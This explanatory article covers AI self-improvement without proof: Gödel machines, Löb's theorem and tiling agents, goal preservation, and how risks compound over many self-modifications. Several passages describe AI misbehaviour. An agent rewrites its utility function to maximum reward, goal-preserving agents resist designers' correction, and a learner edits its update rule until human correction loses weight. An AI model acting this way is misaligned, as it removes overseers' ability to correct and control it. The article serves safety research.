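# Self-improvement without proof in artificial reasoning systems

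## What it means to improve one's own reasoning without proof

A self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) system makes changes to itself and keeps the ones that make it better at its task. Modest versions are common, such as programs that tune their own settings, and some recent systems edit their own source code. All of them must use their current reasoning to judge whether a change is an improvement, even though that reasoning may be what needs repair. The strictest approach is to require a formal proof that the change helps. "Self-improvement without proof" refers to the alternatives, which rely on tests, criticism, rules of thumb or experience.

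The idea of machines improving on their own design is older than most of the technology. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) argued that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) called the process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first machine to far surpass every human intellect would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

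The modern name is recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version makes the next improvement and the ability to improve grows along with everything else. The last condition is demanding, since a program can improve itself without getting steadily better at doing so. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and then runs on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gains reach zero.

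### The parts of a self-improving system

Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own program, parameters or rules of reasoning. The change need not improve the system. Yampolskiy notes, for example, that some computer viruses rewrite their code only to evade detection software.

The system that results from a self-modification is called the successor. It can be treated as a separate agent because little of the original code may remain after enough rewriting, and because the old version has to decide whether to create the new one before it can watch it work. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) accordingly studies an agent that treats its own future versions as an ordinary part of the environment it has to predict. Predicting a successor is hard because it may be smarter than the agent making the prediction.

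Three further terms describe the decision process. The proposer suggests changes, the evaluator scores or judges them, and the acceptance rule determines which to keep based on those results. In Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, for instance, a coding agent proposes edits to its own Python code, and standard sets of programming problems serve as the evaluator.

None of these parts has to stay fixed. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which keeps its evaluator constant during each phase of the search so that scores remain comparable. At checkpoints, a new evaluator can take over if it does better on trusted examples with known answers, and the system then discards the old evaluator's scores. The system still needs something fixed, in this case the trusted examples.

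### Where learning ends and self-modification begins

People disagree about whether every system that learns counts as self-modifying. A pocket calculator's memory changes when someone types in a number, but it still does arithmetic the same way. A learning program changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so it gives different answers after training, but the procedure that adjusts the parameters stays the same. A program with access to its own source code can change that procedure as well.

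In June 2013, readers argued over these cases in the comments under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post presenting work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One commenter held that "pretty much any form of learning is a type of self-modification". Another drew a distinction using the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with a memory tape and a table of rules for acting on it. On this view, a calculator changes what is on the tape, while a self-modifier changes the table. A third pointed out that a universal Turing machine has a fixed table but can imitate a machine whose table changes, so the same process can look fixed at one level of description and self-modifying at another.

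Formal work defines self-modification in different ways. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines a policy as a rule that takes an agent's whole history and returns its next action. Self-modification happens when an action also selects the policy for the next step. Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps revising its estimates of how good each action is, does not count under this definition, because one unchanging rule determines how the estimates respond to every possible history. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) bases the distinction on what the designer fixes in advance. In classical learning theory, the designer fixes the update rule and the family of formulas that the learner can use. A self-modifying learner can choose these too, and can even alter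 the filter that approves its edits.

Good's 1959 definition was that an organization learns if it modifies its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. In "learning of type II", it modifies the procedure that does the modifying, and higher types continue the pattern. Changes therefore differ in how high up they reach, with no single border between ordinary learning and self-improvement. The level of a change matters for safety because a bad parameter leaves intact the procedure that could correct it, while a bad acceptance rule may approve further bad changes.

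### One change, five grounds for accepting it

A chess program cannot search most positions to the end of the game. It looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, with a formula such as

score = w₁ × material + w₂ × mobility + w₃ × king safety.

Each feature measures the program's advantage over its opponent in one respect, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each advantage counts. Suppose the proposer suggests raising the mobility weight from 0.10 to 0.15. What would justify keeping the change?

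A formal proof is a chain of statements, each of which either is an axiom (an assumption the reasoner starts from) or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A machine can check a proof line by line. A set of axioms is consistent if no proof from it ends in a contradiction. Consistency matters because in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a reasoner with inconsistent axioms could prove that any change is an improvement.

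The rules of chess are exact, so the claim that a new evaluation weight in a chess program never turns a winning position into a losing one is either true or false. There are too many positions to check it in practice, and it is probably false, since almost any new weight will lead to worse moves somewhere. The programmer cares more about whether the program wins more often, but proving that requires axioms about the opponents, which no one has. Narrow changes are easier to prove correct, such as a faster routine that returns exactly the same score in every position. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, nonetheless requires a proof that each rewrite is useful before making it.

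A programmer could test the new version statistically by having it play 1,000 games against the old one. Suppose it wins 530 and there are no draws. If the two versions were equally strong, the new one would do at least that well about 3% of the time, so a programmer who tolerates a 5% chance of being fooled by luck would accept the change.

That calculation assumes that the games are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no game's result affects another's and the odds are the same in every game. Two chess programs with no random element, starting from the usual position with the same colours, will play the same game every time, so 1,000 repetitions amount to one observation. Varying the openings fixes this, but a weight that beats the old version may still do badly against unfamiliar opponents. In the 2013 comments, this was raised as an objection to basing self-modification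 on testing at all, the argument being that every change of context breaks the guarantee. The reply was that some statistical methods do not need the i.i.d. assumption, which is true, though each of them needs another assumption in its place.

Repeated testing creates a different problem. If the proposer tries 100 worthless weights and each has a 3% chance of passing, about three will pass. The problem gets worse if the program can also add features to its formula, because with enough features it can fit the results of any 1,000 games, including results due to chance. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under i.i.d. assumptions, a self-modifying learner keeps its guarantee of being able to learn from a finite sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity (roughly, the variety of patterns that can be fit) of all the formulas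 its modifications could ever lead to. They propose accepting a change only if it improves performance on fresh data by a minimum amount and keeps capacity under a cap that depends on the amount of data.

The agent in the model makes a change only after proving that the change raises its utility, its own measure of success, on the available evidence. Even if the proof is correct, the change can be disastrous, because the agent has proved only that the change scores better on this sample, not that it will lead to better play.

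A game-playing program could accept a new weight if the change survives criticism, meaning that a critic, human or machine, searches for positions where the weight leads to a blunder and finds none. Because the critic picks the positions that look most likely to go wrong, it can expose a flaw that random games would almost never reach. But those positions are not a representative sample, so the search can't show how often the new weight fails. If the critic finds no blunder, the strength of that evidence depends on the critic's skill and effort.

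A **heuristic judgement** relies on a rule of thumb that guides a search toward promising options without guaranteeing success. Examples are "mobility matters more in open positions" and a preference for simple formulas. In 1959 Good asked how a machine could recognize that it had improved its way of classifying things. When the data are points that fall into clusters, a formula can measure how well a method separates them. For more general cases he saw no easy criterion, and thought that without an explicit measure one had to "fall back on a feeling of aesthetic pleasure" in a simple and cogent hypothesis. Heuristic judgement takes little work, so in practice it often decides which changes are worth testing.

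A program might accept a suggestion with little or no checking because the proposer has a good record, for example if 45 of its last 50 suggestions turned out well. This works as long as the new suggestion resembles the old ones. A record of good weight changes is weak evidence that a rewrite of the search procedure will also be good. The program must also have had some other way to judge the earlier suggestions.

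### Competence and goals

So far "better" has meant better at chess. Improvement is harder to define for general-purpose software because, as Yampolskiy points out, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. Even a more skilled successor may not pursue the same goals as the agent that made it. Keeping those goals is a separate property, called goal preservation.

Everitt and colleagues show the gap with another chess player, this time a generally intelligent agent that submits its moves as text and receives a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move, and the command resets its utility function, the rule by which it values outcomes, so that every outcome has the maximum value. Whether the agent sends the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

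- If it values future outcomes by whatever utility function it will have at the time, it sends the command, and winning at chess no longer matters to it.
- If it values them by its present function but ignores how a modification would alter its later behaviour, it is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident.
- If it uses its present function and also foresees the altered behaviour, it declines, because its successor would win fewer games.

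Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain in value, and Everitt and colleagues show that the result holds without that restriction. Their theorem covers an ideal agent, one that chooses optimally from the start and knows what each modification does. It does not rule out that such an agent would tamper with the chess software that reports the wins. An agent that preserves its goal will also resist its designers' attempts to change that goal, even if they gave it the wrong one.

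The five grounds differ in how well they guard against a change in the program's goal. A match with an outside scorekeeper can reveal that a program has drifted into capturing pieces for their own sake, because that program loses games. It can't reveal a change that leaves play intact during the match and alters the goal later. A critic who reads the code might find such a change. A proof could rule it out, but only if someone can write the goal down exactly. A rule of thumb such as "never edit the code that defines winning" is crude, but unlike a long record of won games, it bears directly on the goal.

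A system that modifies itself can also stop responding to correction, a related loss that is even harder to see. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe a learner that responds to both task reward and human correction, and that edits its update rule until correction has almost no weight. Its performance can keep rising while its overseers lose the ability to correct it. The evidence so far is a small synthetic study, and Wang et al. do not claim to have found the effect in deployed systems, but the case shows why a test of present behaviour can miss the damage.

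### Average gains and rare disasters

A change can also raise average performance while adding a small chance of a terrible outcome. Suppose the program wins 55% of its games with the new mobility weight, but in one unusual kind of position the weight makes the score overflow the computer's number format, and the program gives away its queen. This hardly matters in chess, because each such mistake loses only one game. The average is therefore the right thing to measure, and a match measures it well.

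The same match provides little evidence about the overflow. If 1,000 games pass without an overflow, the programmer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. That bound is too weak when a single failure would be catastrophic, and *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* rejects statistical testing for such changes. Its main example is code that affects how a system represents or interprets its goals. The post calls for a failure rate so low that the total risk stays negligible over very many modifications. It turns to proof because a theorem covers every case that its axioms describe, including cases that no tester thought of. The guarantee is only as strong as those axioms, so a proof that treats the computer's numbers as unlimited in size will miss the overflow.

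Criticism can also expose rare failures, because a critic who suspects an overflow can construct a position that triggers one. Heuristics help when someone has met the problem before and turned it into a rule. Past performance is the weakest guide, because when a single disaster would have ended a system, every system still running has a clean record, including those that were just lucky.

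## Proof as the condition for self-modification, and its limits

The Gödel machine is the best-known design that accepts only proof as grounds for changing itself, and it may rewrite any part of its own code. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. His proof used formulas that refer to themselves, and the machine's proofs likewise refer to the program searching for them.

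### How a Gödel machine works

The machine begins with two programs running side by side. One is a problem solver that deals with the outside world, and it can be a poor one. The other is a proof searcher. The machine runs for T time steps in all, and its usual measure of success at time t is the total reward it can expect from then on:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the expected value given the current state of the machine and its surroundings. A designer could choose another measure, such as the worst-case reward.

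Before the machine starts, the designer gives it axioms about:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the contents of that memory at the start, including the code of both programs
- the environment, or whatever the designer knows about how the world will respond to the machine's outputs
- the goal, including the rewards and the cost of computing time
- arithmetic, probability and logic

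The code can contain a full description of itself, because a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

The searcher runs small programs that write proofs line by line. These programs can add lines only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, so they can't add an invalid step. One instruction reads part of the machine's memory and adds the contents as a new theorem. This lets the machine use what it observes and saves work, because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it does.

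Along with the proof, the small program writes a candidate replacement for the machine's software. The search succeeds when the proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch to the replacement at time t₁) > u(keep running the present software at time t₁)

The machine checks that it still has time to act before t₁, sets a bit that marks the decision, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to the replacement. The replacement can then overwrite all the old software, including the proof searcher. The theorem has to specify a time because the machine's state keeps changing during the proof search.

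The proof only has to show which utility is higher, not the value of either. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. If making the change takes a negligible fraction of the machine's lifetime, he expects it to be easy to prove that the change is worth the time, whatever the exact gain.

The utility of keeping the present software accounts for everything that software would later do, including switching to any better replacement it might find. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that it is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", but it need not be the best possible rewrite. A mediocre replacement found today can qualify if the searcher would need a century to find an excellent one. His theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, not that they are true, so a rewrite accepted on the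 basis of a false axiom may do harm.

The utility of switching includes the effects of every later change that the replacement would make. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine needs no separate mechanism for learning how to learn, or for learning how to do that better, because one proof covers all the levels. The machine can change its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better by the standard of the old one.

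### Why no full implementation exists

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, partly because its axioms are hard to write. A chip's specification describes the hardware fairly well, but an assistant that works with people would need axioms about people. Schmidhuber allows very weak assumptions, for example that the world follows some computable probability distribution, but the machine can then prove fewer rewrites useful.

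The search is also slow. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of its time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. In a language of 10 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets a share of about 10⁻²⁰, so finding the proof takes roughly 10²⁰ times as long as running the right program directly. Schmidhuber counts this as optimal in one technical sense, because the factor stays the same however hard the problem is. The machine might later prove that a faster searcher is better, but it would have to find that proof with the slow one. A stronger theorem prover would shorten the search, though it wouldn't supply the axioms. Schmidhuber left open which useful theorems a builder should put in at the start so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

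Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, call the design "notoriously difficult to implement". They attribute the difficulty to the complexity of a system that must contain a description of everything it might change. They add that the builders of working systems have given up on proof and use statistical evidence instead.

Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must pass over any real improvement that can't be proved from its axioms. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this limit, because he thinks that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people routinely improve software without proof. The chess programmer in the earlier example accepted a new weight after a match of 1,000 games. A Gödel machine could do the same only after proving that accepting changes based on such matches raises its expected reward.

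### Löb's theorem

Even with perfect axioms and unlimited computing power, a further difficulty would arise when the successor also acts on proofs, as the successor of a proof-based system normally would. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems, and suppose it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. T can then express statements about its own proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols and numbers can encode strings. Löb's theorem holds for any statement φ:

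If T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem implies that T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ" only when T already proves φ. This is surprising, because the sentence says only that T's proofs are reliable. For example, if T could prove this sentence for the false statement 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent.

The theorem follows from another result of Gödel's, that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", and we add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that φ is not provable in T, because otherwise φ would be true. This is equivalent to proving that the new axiom causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it is therefore inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T produces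 a contradiction, T proves φ.

### Why an agent can't approve its own copy

Fallenstein and Soares apply the theorem to a simplified relative of the Gödel machine. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but not fully trusted component suggests a different action, with a proof in T that this action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default if it is not.

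Suppose the suggestion is to create a successor with the same design, the same theory T and an equally good default. The agent might try to approve it with this argument:

1. The successor will take either its default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If T proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is.
3. So whatever the successor does will be at least as good as the default.

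The Löbian obstacle arises when the agent has to infer that a statement is true because T proves it. The agent reasons in T, so T would have to prove that this inference is valid for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T would then also prove that every possible action, including the disastrous ones, is at least as good as the default. No theory whose theorems are all true can prove that. The agent therefore can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself, although its designers used the same argument to convince themselves that the original was safe.

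The name "tiling agents" comes from the work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that first described the obstacle. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with the same goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The wider problem is how an agent can have good reason to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. This is known as Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't foresee what minds much smarter than theirs would do. An agent that could predict every action of its successor could judge those actions one by one, without assuming that T's proofs are reliable.

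### Weaker and weaker theories

One way around the obstacle is to have each successor use a weaker theory than its maker. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of modern mathematics. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the assumption that whatever T₁ proves is true, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, because the axioms of T₇ include the assumption that whatever T₆ proves is true. Löb's theorem does not apply, since it concerns what a theory can prove about its own proofs.

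The successor can approve another that uses T₅, but after seven rewrites the chain reaches T₀, which contains no assumption about the reliability of a theory below it. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites. Each successor would still be able to prove less than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the system.

Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of theories in which each one proves that the next is reliable, and all of them prove only true statements. This proven reliability covers only claims that some condition a computer can check holds at every time step. One such claim could be that, for every t, the AI has not destroyed the world by time t. An agent that needs only claims of this kind could go on approving successors indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares adapted the idea to an agent that values distant rewards less than near ones, but in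 2014 they still regarded a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent designed to trust its successors more can end up trusting them too much. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave everything unchanged until the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed eventually. It concludes that waiting is fine, because the button gets pressed either way. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

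An agent whose theory proves its own reliability can carry out this argument formally because, by Löb's theorem, such a theory is inconsistent. An agent that uses ZFC can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button if that is its default action. The Löbian obstacle prevents a mistake here, and any way around the obstacle has to avoid reintroducing the mistake.

Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't automatically help. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that assigns probabilities to logical statements, partly to get around the obstacle. Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox arises in this system in almost the same form. Logical induction, developed later, also uses probabilities but bases an agent's trust in its reasoning on experience. The button argument can't be made directly in Fallenstein's infinite sequence of theories, because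 "someone will press the button at some time" is not a claim about every time step.

### What this means for the Gödel machine

A Gödel machine carries on unchanged unless it can prove that switching to a rewrite is strictly better, which makes the obstacle worse. The machine can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could prove anything, so it might happen to choose the best possible action. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't rule this out, and so can't prove that any action is strictly better than carrying on.

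That conclusion is slightly too broad. Schmidhuber imagines a world in which nothing brings more reward than pressing a lever repeatedly. A machine in that world can prove that it should stop its preparations and start pressing, because any delay loses reward that no later action could recover. The new program doesn't act on any further proofs, so the machine doesn't need to rely on them.

His example of a faster proof searcher is a harder case, because finding proofs sooner helps only if it is good to act on them, and the machine can't show this in general. None of this contradicts Schmidhuber's theorem. If its axioms are true, every rewrite a Gödel machine accepts is an improvement by its own measure, but the machine may be unable to accept many rewrites its designers would want.

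### Must an agent vouch for its millionth descendant?

How much the obstacle matters depends on whether an agent needs a general argument about all its successors. In an online exchange with Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, Benja Fallenstein argued that it does. If one AI builds a second, which builds a third, and so on up to the millionth, the first can't check the millionth in detail, because a far smarter system designed it using principles the first doesn't understand. The first can reason only that the millionth will be safe because its maker builds only safe systems, and that the maker does so because of how it was itself built. To reason this way, an agent has to trust the proofs of its descendants.

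Steinhardt replied that an agent chooses its successors, and can choose ones that are easy to verify. Suppose a program is going to replace the routine that picks its actions, and must establish that from some point on the new routine will always do better than the old one. Probably no method can settle this for every possible routine, but the program only has to settle it for the one it picks. It could sort the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and draw a diagram of every move between groups that might occur. As long as the diagram includes all the real moves, even if it also includes some impossible ones, whatever holds for the diagram holds for the program, and a computer can check a finite diagram completely. Steinhardt pointed out that such methods already work on fairly complex software. More simply, the program could require a proof of safety with every proposed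 change. This would exclude safe changes that can't be proved safe, but he didn't think that was a serious loss.

Fallenstein answered that research on the obstacle begins with the demand for a proof with every change. Anyone reassured by this rule assumes that a change proved safe is in fact safe. People can assume this freely, but an agent must assume it too when it judges a successor that will follow the same rule. Existing verification tools check the details of one program, and might show, for example, that a loop must end because a counter drops by one on each pass. Fallenstein doubted that such tools could show that a program will build another program that goes on to build a third, on hardware it has yet to find, and that none of these programs will do harm.

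Steinhardt's reply works as long as each successor keeps to a form its maker can analyse, because then the obstacle never comes up. It doesn't help with a successor that is better because it thinks in ways its maker can't follow. He also suspected that good enough reasoning need not look like formal proof, since people predict themselves and one another fairly well without running into Löb's theorem. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning avoids the obstacle, but thought it too unreliable for billions of self-modifications. That claim depends on how small risks add up. When Steinhardt asked for a concrete case, Fallenstein admitted not knowing how to specify any general AI that acts in the real world, and could offer only simplified models.

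### What the obstacle does not show

The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent from using a theory T to prove that whatever it or its successor proves in T is true. It is easy to confuse with the more general fact that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it is safe. Fallenstein and Steinhardt agreed that this general fact does little to limit an agent that can choose which programs to consider. The Löbian obstacle doesn't imply that self-modification is unsafe, or that an agent can't have good evidence that its proofs are reliable.

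*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an online essay, argues that such evidence is all anyone has. Whether a logic gives true conclusions depends on how its symbols match the world, which no proof inside the logic can establish. For example, a chess program whose rules omit castling can reason flawlessly and still be wrong about the game. The essay recommends that an agent believe without proof that its logic is reliable, test that belief against experience and revise it when it fails. Such an agent will accept a proof from any source as readily as one of its own.

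A reader objected that the agent then reasons with its logic plus an extra belief. It has grounds to trust an agent that uses the logic alone, but not one that also acts on the belief, as its own future self will. The author replied that the agent needn't care what its successor believes, so long as the successor's proofs are in the original logic. This is right for an assistant that only supplies proofs, but less convincing for a successor that has to build its own successors, because it also needs the belief, and its maker has to judge decisions that depend on it. The reader also complained, with some justice, that the essay never specifies an agent that behaves differently from the ones that run into the obstacle.

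*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes its formal model as very far from how a realistic AI would work, but defends it by analogy with chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with infinite computing power doesn't tell anyone how to build a practical chess computer, but someone who lacks even that knowledge must be confused about the game. One critic in the comments thought there were so many possible models of a self-improving AI that work on any single one would probably prove irrelevant. The reply was that a precise model lets people say exactly what it fails to do, which is progress on a problem that nobody yet knows how to state.

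### A claim that certification is impossible

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims a much broader limit, that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety. The central result applies Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The property here is that a program remains safe, or remains unsafe, after its next self-modification.

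The proof is sound, but it depends on particular assumptions. A program that never produces any output must count as unsafe both before and after modification. How a program changes must depend only on what it does, not on how its code is written. Most importantly, the modification procedure must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The theorem therefore does not cover a procedure that always keeps safe programs safe, which is what the defenders of proof are trying to build. They also do not need an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program, because an agent can reject any change for which it finds no proof.

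This theorem does not support the preprint's stronger conclusion that, even when a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. One of the preprint's own examples is a counterexample. In it, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the modification keeps the output for the input 0 and removes all the others. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The difficult part is determining whether the original program was safe, but the conclusion is about programs already known to be safe.

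Gumbau Mezquita also shows that a verifier can miss a fault if it checks only a finite number of a program's outputs. This limits testing, but not a proof that works from the code. For example, anyone who reads a program whose only instruction is "return 0" knows what it does on infinitely many inputs.

The preprint also makes an argument about AI systems that supervise one another. It assumes that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it checks and must also modify itself, so every supervisor needs another one above it. Fallenstein and Soares's agent suggests otherwise, because its proof checker can be simple and fixed even if the component that finds the proofs is far more capable.

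### Introspection and the Gödel machine

Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition for self-improvement. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively without human help only if it can simulate its own operation and use the result to choose its changes. They call this ability introspection. Their formal model of it relies on the logician Stephen Kleene's theorem that any computable procedure for turning programs into other programs leaves at least one program's behavior unchanged.

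Zhang and colleagues apply Kleene's theorem to a procedure that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and produces a modified program. The theorem guarantees that some program does all this to its own code. They claim that, with suitable scoring and modification steps, such a program makes rewrites equivalent to those of a Gödel machine and inherits its guarantee of global optimality.

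Kleene's theorem shows that a program can examine itself, but not that it will improve. The model assumes that the designer has chosen scoring and modification steps that make each version better than the last. For the model to match a Gödel machine, those steps would have to produce the same kind of proofs. If the equivalence holds, the Löbian obstacle would therefore apply to the program too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that introspection alone doesn't guarantee steady gains.

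The argument that a complete self-description is necessary is also limited to finite, self-contained programs that can deliberately turn themselves into any other program. Current self-improving systems are not self-contained, since they depend on outside benchmarks and human-designed evaluation criteria. Lacking a complete self-description therefore doesn't show that they can't improve.

Zhang and colleagues also reviewed studies from 2022 to 2026 on self-knowledge in language models, and found conflicting results. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it. Another study compared 21 models and found no sign that they had special access to their own workings. They conclude that current models have partial self-knowledge, but that there is no evidence that any of them meets the formal definition. One reason is that a language model has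 far too many parameters to read them all at once. An agent built around such a model may be able to rewrite the surrounding code but still be unable to inspect or change the model that does most of its reasoning.

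## Whether small risks add up over many self-modifications

Fallenstein's doubts about human reasoning come from Yudkowsky's argument against relying on tests for changes that could corrupt an agent's goals. The argument, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, has four premises:

- A self-improving AI will make very many changes to itself, perhaps a billion.
- Each change that it accepts because of tests has its own chance of being a disaster, even if all the earlier changes went well.
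- A disaster is permanent, because an agent with corrupted goals will not want the old ones back.
- Proofs from true axioms carry no separate chance of this kind, so they stay as reliable after a billion changes as after one.

Yudkowsky accepted some risk even with proofs, because the axioms might be false, which would make the proofs worthless. But the designers take that risk only once, while they take the risk from testing again with every change.

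Let p be the per-step failure probability, the chance that one accepted change is a serious mistake, given that the earlier ones were not. If p is the same at every step, the chance of getting through n changes safely is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

With p = 10⁻⁶ and a thousand changes, the total risk is only 0.1%. With a billion changes, np is 1,000 and the chance of survival is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴³⁴.

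To keep the total risk over a billion changes at 1%, p has to be about 10⁻¹¹. By the same arithmetic as in the chess match, showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10¹¹ independent trials without a failure. At one trial per millisecond, testing a single change would take more than nine years.

These figures describe what a tester can establish and do not show that the changes are dangerous. A change that has passed only a thousand trials may be harmless.

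### How many dangerous changes there would be

Jonah Sinick, who criticized the post in its comments, pointed out that people constantly make small changes to themselves without serious problems. Yudkowsky replied that people don't make billions of changes in a row, so their success is no evidence that human-quality reasoning could handle that many. Sinick asked why an AI would need to make billions when people do not. One possible reason, given earlier in the exchange, was that many gains might come from small changes, in which case a single rule for all changes would be neater than a special case for the small ones. Sinick also suggested building a limited AI first and using it to help work out how to keep goals stable.

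Yudkowsky's argument also applies only to changes that could cause a catastrophe. One commenter imagined an AI that bakes cakes with a robot arm, in a box that also contains a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module, assumed to be bug-free, vetoes any action that might press the button, and it must also approve the AI's edits to its own code. The commenter asked whether the module would have any reason to veto a faster sorting routine. If only a thousand of a billion changes could affect the AI's goals, a risk of 10⁻⁶ per change would be tolerable.

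Yudkowsky drew a similar line in October 2013, when he defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work to Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, as recorded in Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He was content to put a statistically trained vision system into a safe AI, because it would affect only what the AI believes. He was much more nervous about a method that mutates the rules for choosing actions, runs them in simulation and keeps whichever rule worked best. If those actions include self-modifications, one error can distort the purpose of every later version. The number of dangerous changes therefore depends on how well designers can isolate the code that controls goals and self-modification.

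### Whether the risk falls over time

Sinick also pointed out that the risk doesn't have to be the same at every step. If the chances of critical failure are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total is under 2%, however long the series. Independent events can have different probabilities, so the chances can fall even if the failures are statistically independent, which one person had questioned. The same person's better objection was that something has to make the chances fall. Outside help over a long period might do it, though this person thought neither the help nor the time was likely to be available.

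Sinick's example was the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time and then came closer to steady growth. He expected an AI's goals to become more stable in a similar way. The analogy is weak because an economy can recover from a bad year, while the argument is about irreversible failures.

The risk per change could fall much more slowly than in Sinick's series. If the risk at the kth change is 0.01/k, the chance of getting through a billion changes is still about 81%. A system might achieve this by using its growing computing power to check each change more carefully, but it would need to have that policy from the start. Another commenter noted that a program could just as well accept a risk of 10⁻¹⁰ at every change to save computing. Over a billion changes, that adds up to nearly 10%.

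Tests could not confirm that the risk was falling as fast as in Sinick's series. By the tenth change the risk would be 10⁻¹¹, and confirming that would already take 3 × 10¹¹ trials.

A different objection is that the failures may have a common cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system's way of judging changes has a flaw that ruins one change in a thousand, and a 99% chance that it has no flaw. The risk at the first change is then 10⁻⁵. If every change independently carried that risk, the chance of surviving a billion changes would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but it is actually 99%. Each change that goes well makes the flaw less likely, so the risk at the next change falls.

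A clean record is good evidence only against frequent failures. Ten good changes in a row nearly rule out a flaw that ruins half of all changes, but they are almost no evidence against one that ruins one in a million. Yudkowsky's wording also allows for failures with common causes, because he was concerned only with the risk that remains at each step even when all earlier steps have gone well. The arithmetic applies to that remaining risk, and nobody in these exchanges estimated its size.

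### Whether anyone could correct a mistake

The chess programmer in the earlier example can undo a bad weight by reloading the old one. If people could catch 99.9% of disastrous changes in time to undo them, a per-step risk of 10⁻⁶ would drop to 10⁻⁹. The chance of getting through a billion changes would rise from practically nothing to about 37%. To bring the total risk down to 1%, they would have to catch 99.999% of disastrous changes.

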